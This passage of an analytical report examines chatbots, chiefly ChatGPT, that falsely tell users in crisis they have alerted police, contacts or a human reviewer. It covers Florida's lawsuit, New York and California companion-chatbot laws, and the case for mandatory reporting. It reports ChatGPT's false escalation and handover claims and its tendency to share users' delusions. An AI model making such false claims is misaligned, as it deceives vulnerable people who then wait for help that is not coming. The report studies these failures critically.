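Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation depend on whether the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. OpenAI knew by October 2025 at the latest that ChatGPT had made such claims, because it had answered when Adler asked about them. That knowledge would help a case about later conversations more than one about Brooks's. These are interpretations of the statute, and no court is known to have applied it to a chatbot's false claim of escalation.

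The injunction Florida wants against OpenAI may not cover false claims of escalation. It would bar the company from misrepresenting or failing to warn of ChatGPT's risks, and a false promise that the police will come may not count as a statement about risk.

### Companion-chatbot laws

New York State and California both require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion, although people plainly use it as one.

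As enacted, neither law prohibits a false claim of reporting. Their disclosure rules come closest. New York requires regular notices that the user is not communicating with a human. California requires a notice when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were communicating with one. Shamblin's handover message could fall under the California rule, because a user who believed it would expect the next reply to come from a person. Brooks's case would not, because he always knew he was writing to a machine and was misled by a claim about people elsewhere.

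California also makes operators publish their suicide protocols. A user or relative could then compare a chatbot's promise with the published protocol, although someone in Enneking's position is unlikely to look for it.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders set no rules about what a chatbot may claim.

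### Whether chatbots should be able to report

Shamblin's parents and Brooks are asking the courts to require alerts to a user's emergency contacts, which would make some of the false promises true. Trusted Contact meets part of this request, but only for users who choose it in advance. It covers self-harm but not delusions, which Brooks's suit includes.

The simplest argument for a duty to report is that human therapists have one. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it alerted nobody to the risk, as the law would have obliged a human therapist to do. Many people now tell a chatbot what they might once have told a professional, and if they tell nobody else, nobody else can raise the alarm. Florida's lawyers cite a survey by Common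 Sense Media, a child advocacy group, in which 33% of adolescent users had discussed important or serious matters with an AI instead of a person.

OpenAI is in a different position from a therapist, who has met the client, can ask questions over several sessions and knows whom to call. OpenAI may have little more than an email address, and people can use ChatGPT without an account. A therapist also has a few dozen clients, while OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that estimate is right, spending ten minutes on each of them would take 200,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 5,000 people. The company could rank cases by severity and review only the worst, but it would be relying on software whose errors it has not published.

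Mistakes can be dangerous. Nolan reports that the officers who shot Alexander Taylor had come because his father hoped they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Officers would have even less information if the call came from a company that had never met the person. Alerting a friend or relative carries less of this danger, though some users' families are part of what they are trying to escape.

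OpenAI cites privacy only as a reason not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but its critics see it as a reason to report less of every kind. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious when they learned in August 2025 that the company might pass threats against others to the police. They worried that people would stop confiding in the chatbot. Someone who knows that mentioning suicide could bring the police may not mention it, and then the chatbot would not give them a hotline number.

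People's anger at an announcement is weak evidence that they will change what they write, and nobody seems to have measured whether they did. It would help to compare how openly users discuss suicide before and after they enrol a trusted contact, though only OpenAI could do this. The result would understate the effect of a compulsory scheme, because users who enrol have already accepted the idea of an alert.

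A false claim of reporting has the drawbacks of a real report without the benefit. A user who fears the police may stop writing when ChatGPT tells him it has alerted someone, while a user who wants help may wait for help that isn't coming. Both critics and supporters of mandatory reporting therefore have reason to want the false claims to end.

They would have more reason to disagree about giving the model itself a reporting tool. In a delusional spiral, a model tends to share the user's belief, and its judgement is worst in the conversations where a report would matter most. If ChatGPT had been able to contact the police, it might have reported the bomb that Taka, the Japanese neurologist, imagined was in his backpack. OpenAI currently avoids this by using separate software for detection and having people decide whether to report.

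Most of these objections do not apply when the user asks for the report. Brooks wanted OpenAI to read his conversation, so a report would not have invaded his privacy or surprised him. A company could give its chatbot a tool that sends the transcript to a review team after the user confirms. The tool would then show a case number generated by the software and an honest estimate of when someone will read the transcript. The team would receive many reports of imaginary discoveries, including some from people like Brooks, whom the company failed to find on its own. A reviewer who recognised the pattern could write back to them.
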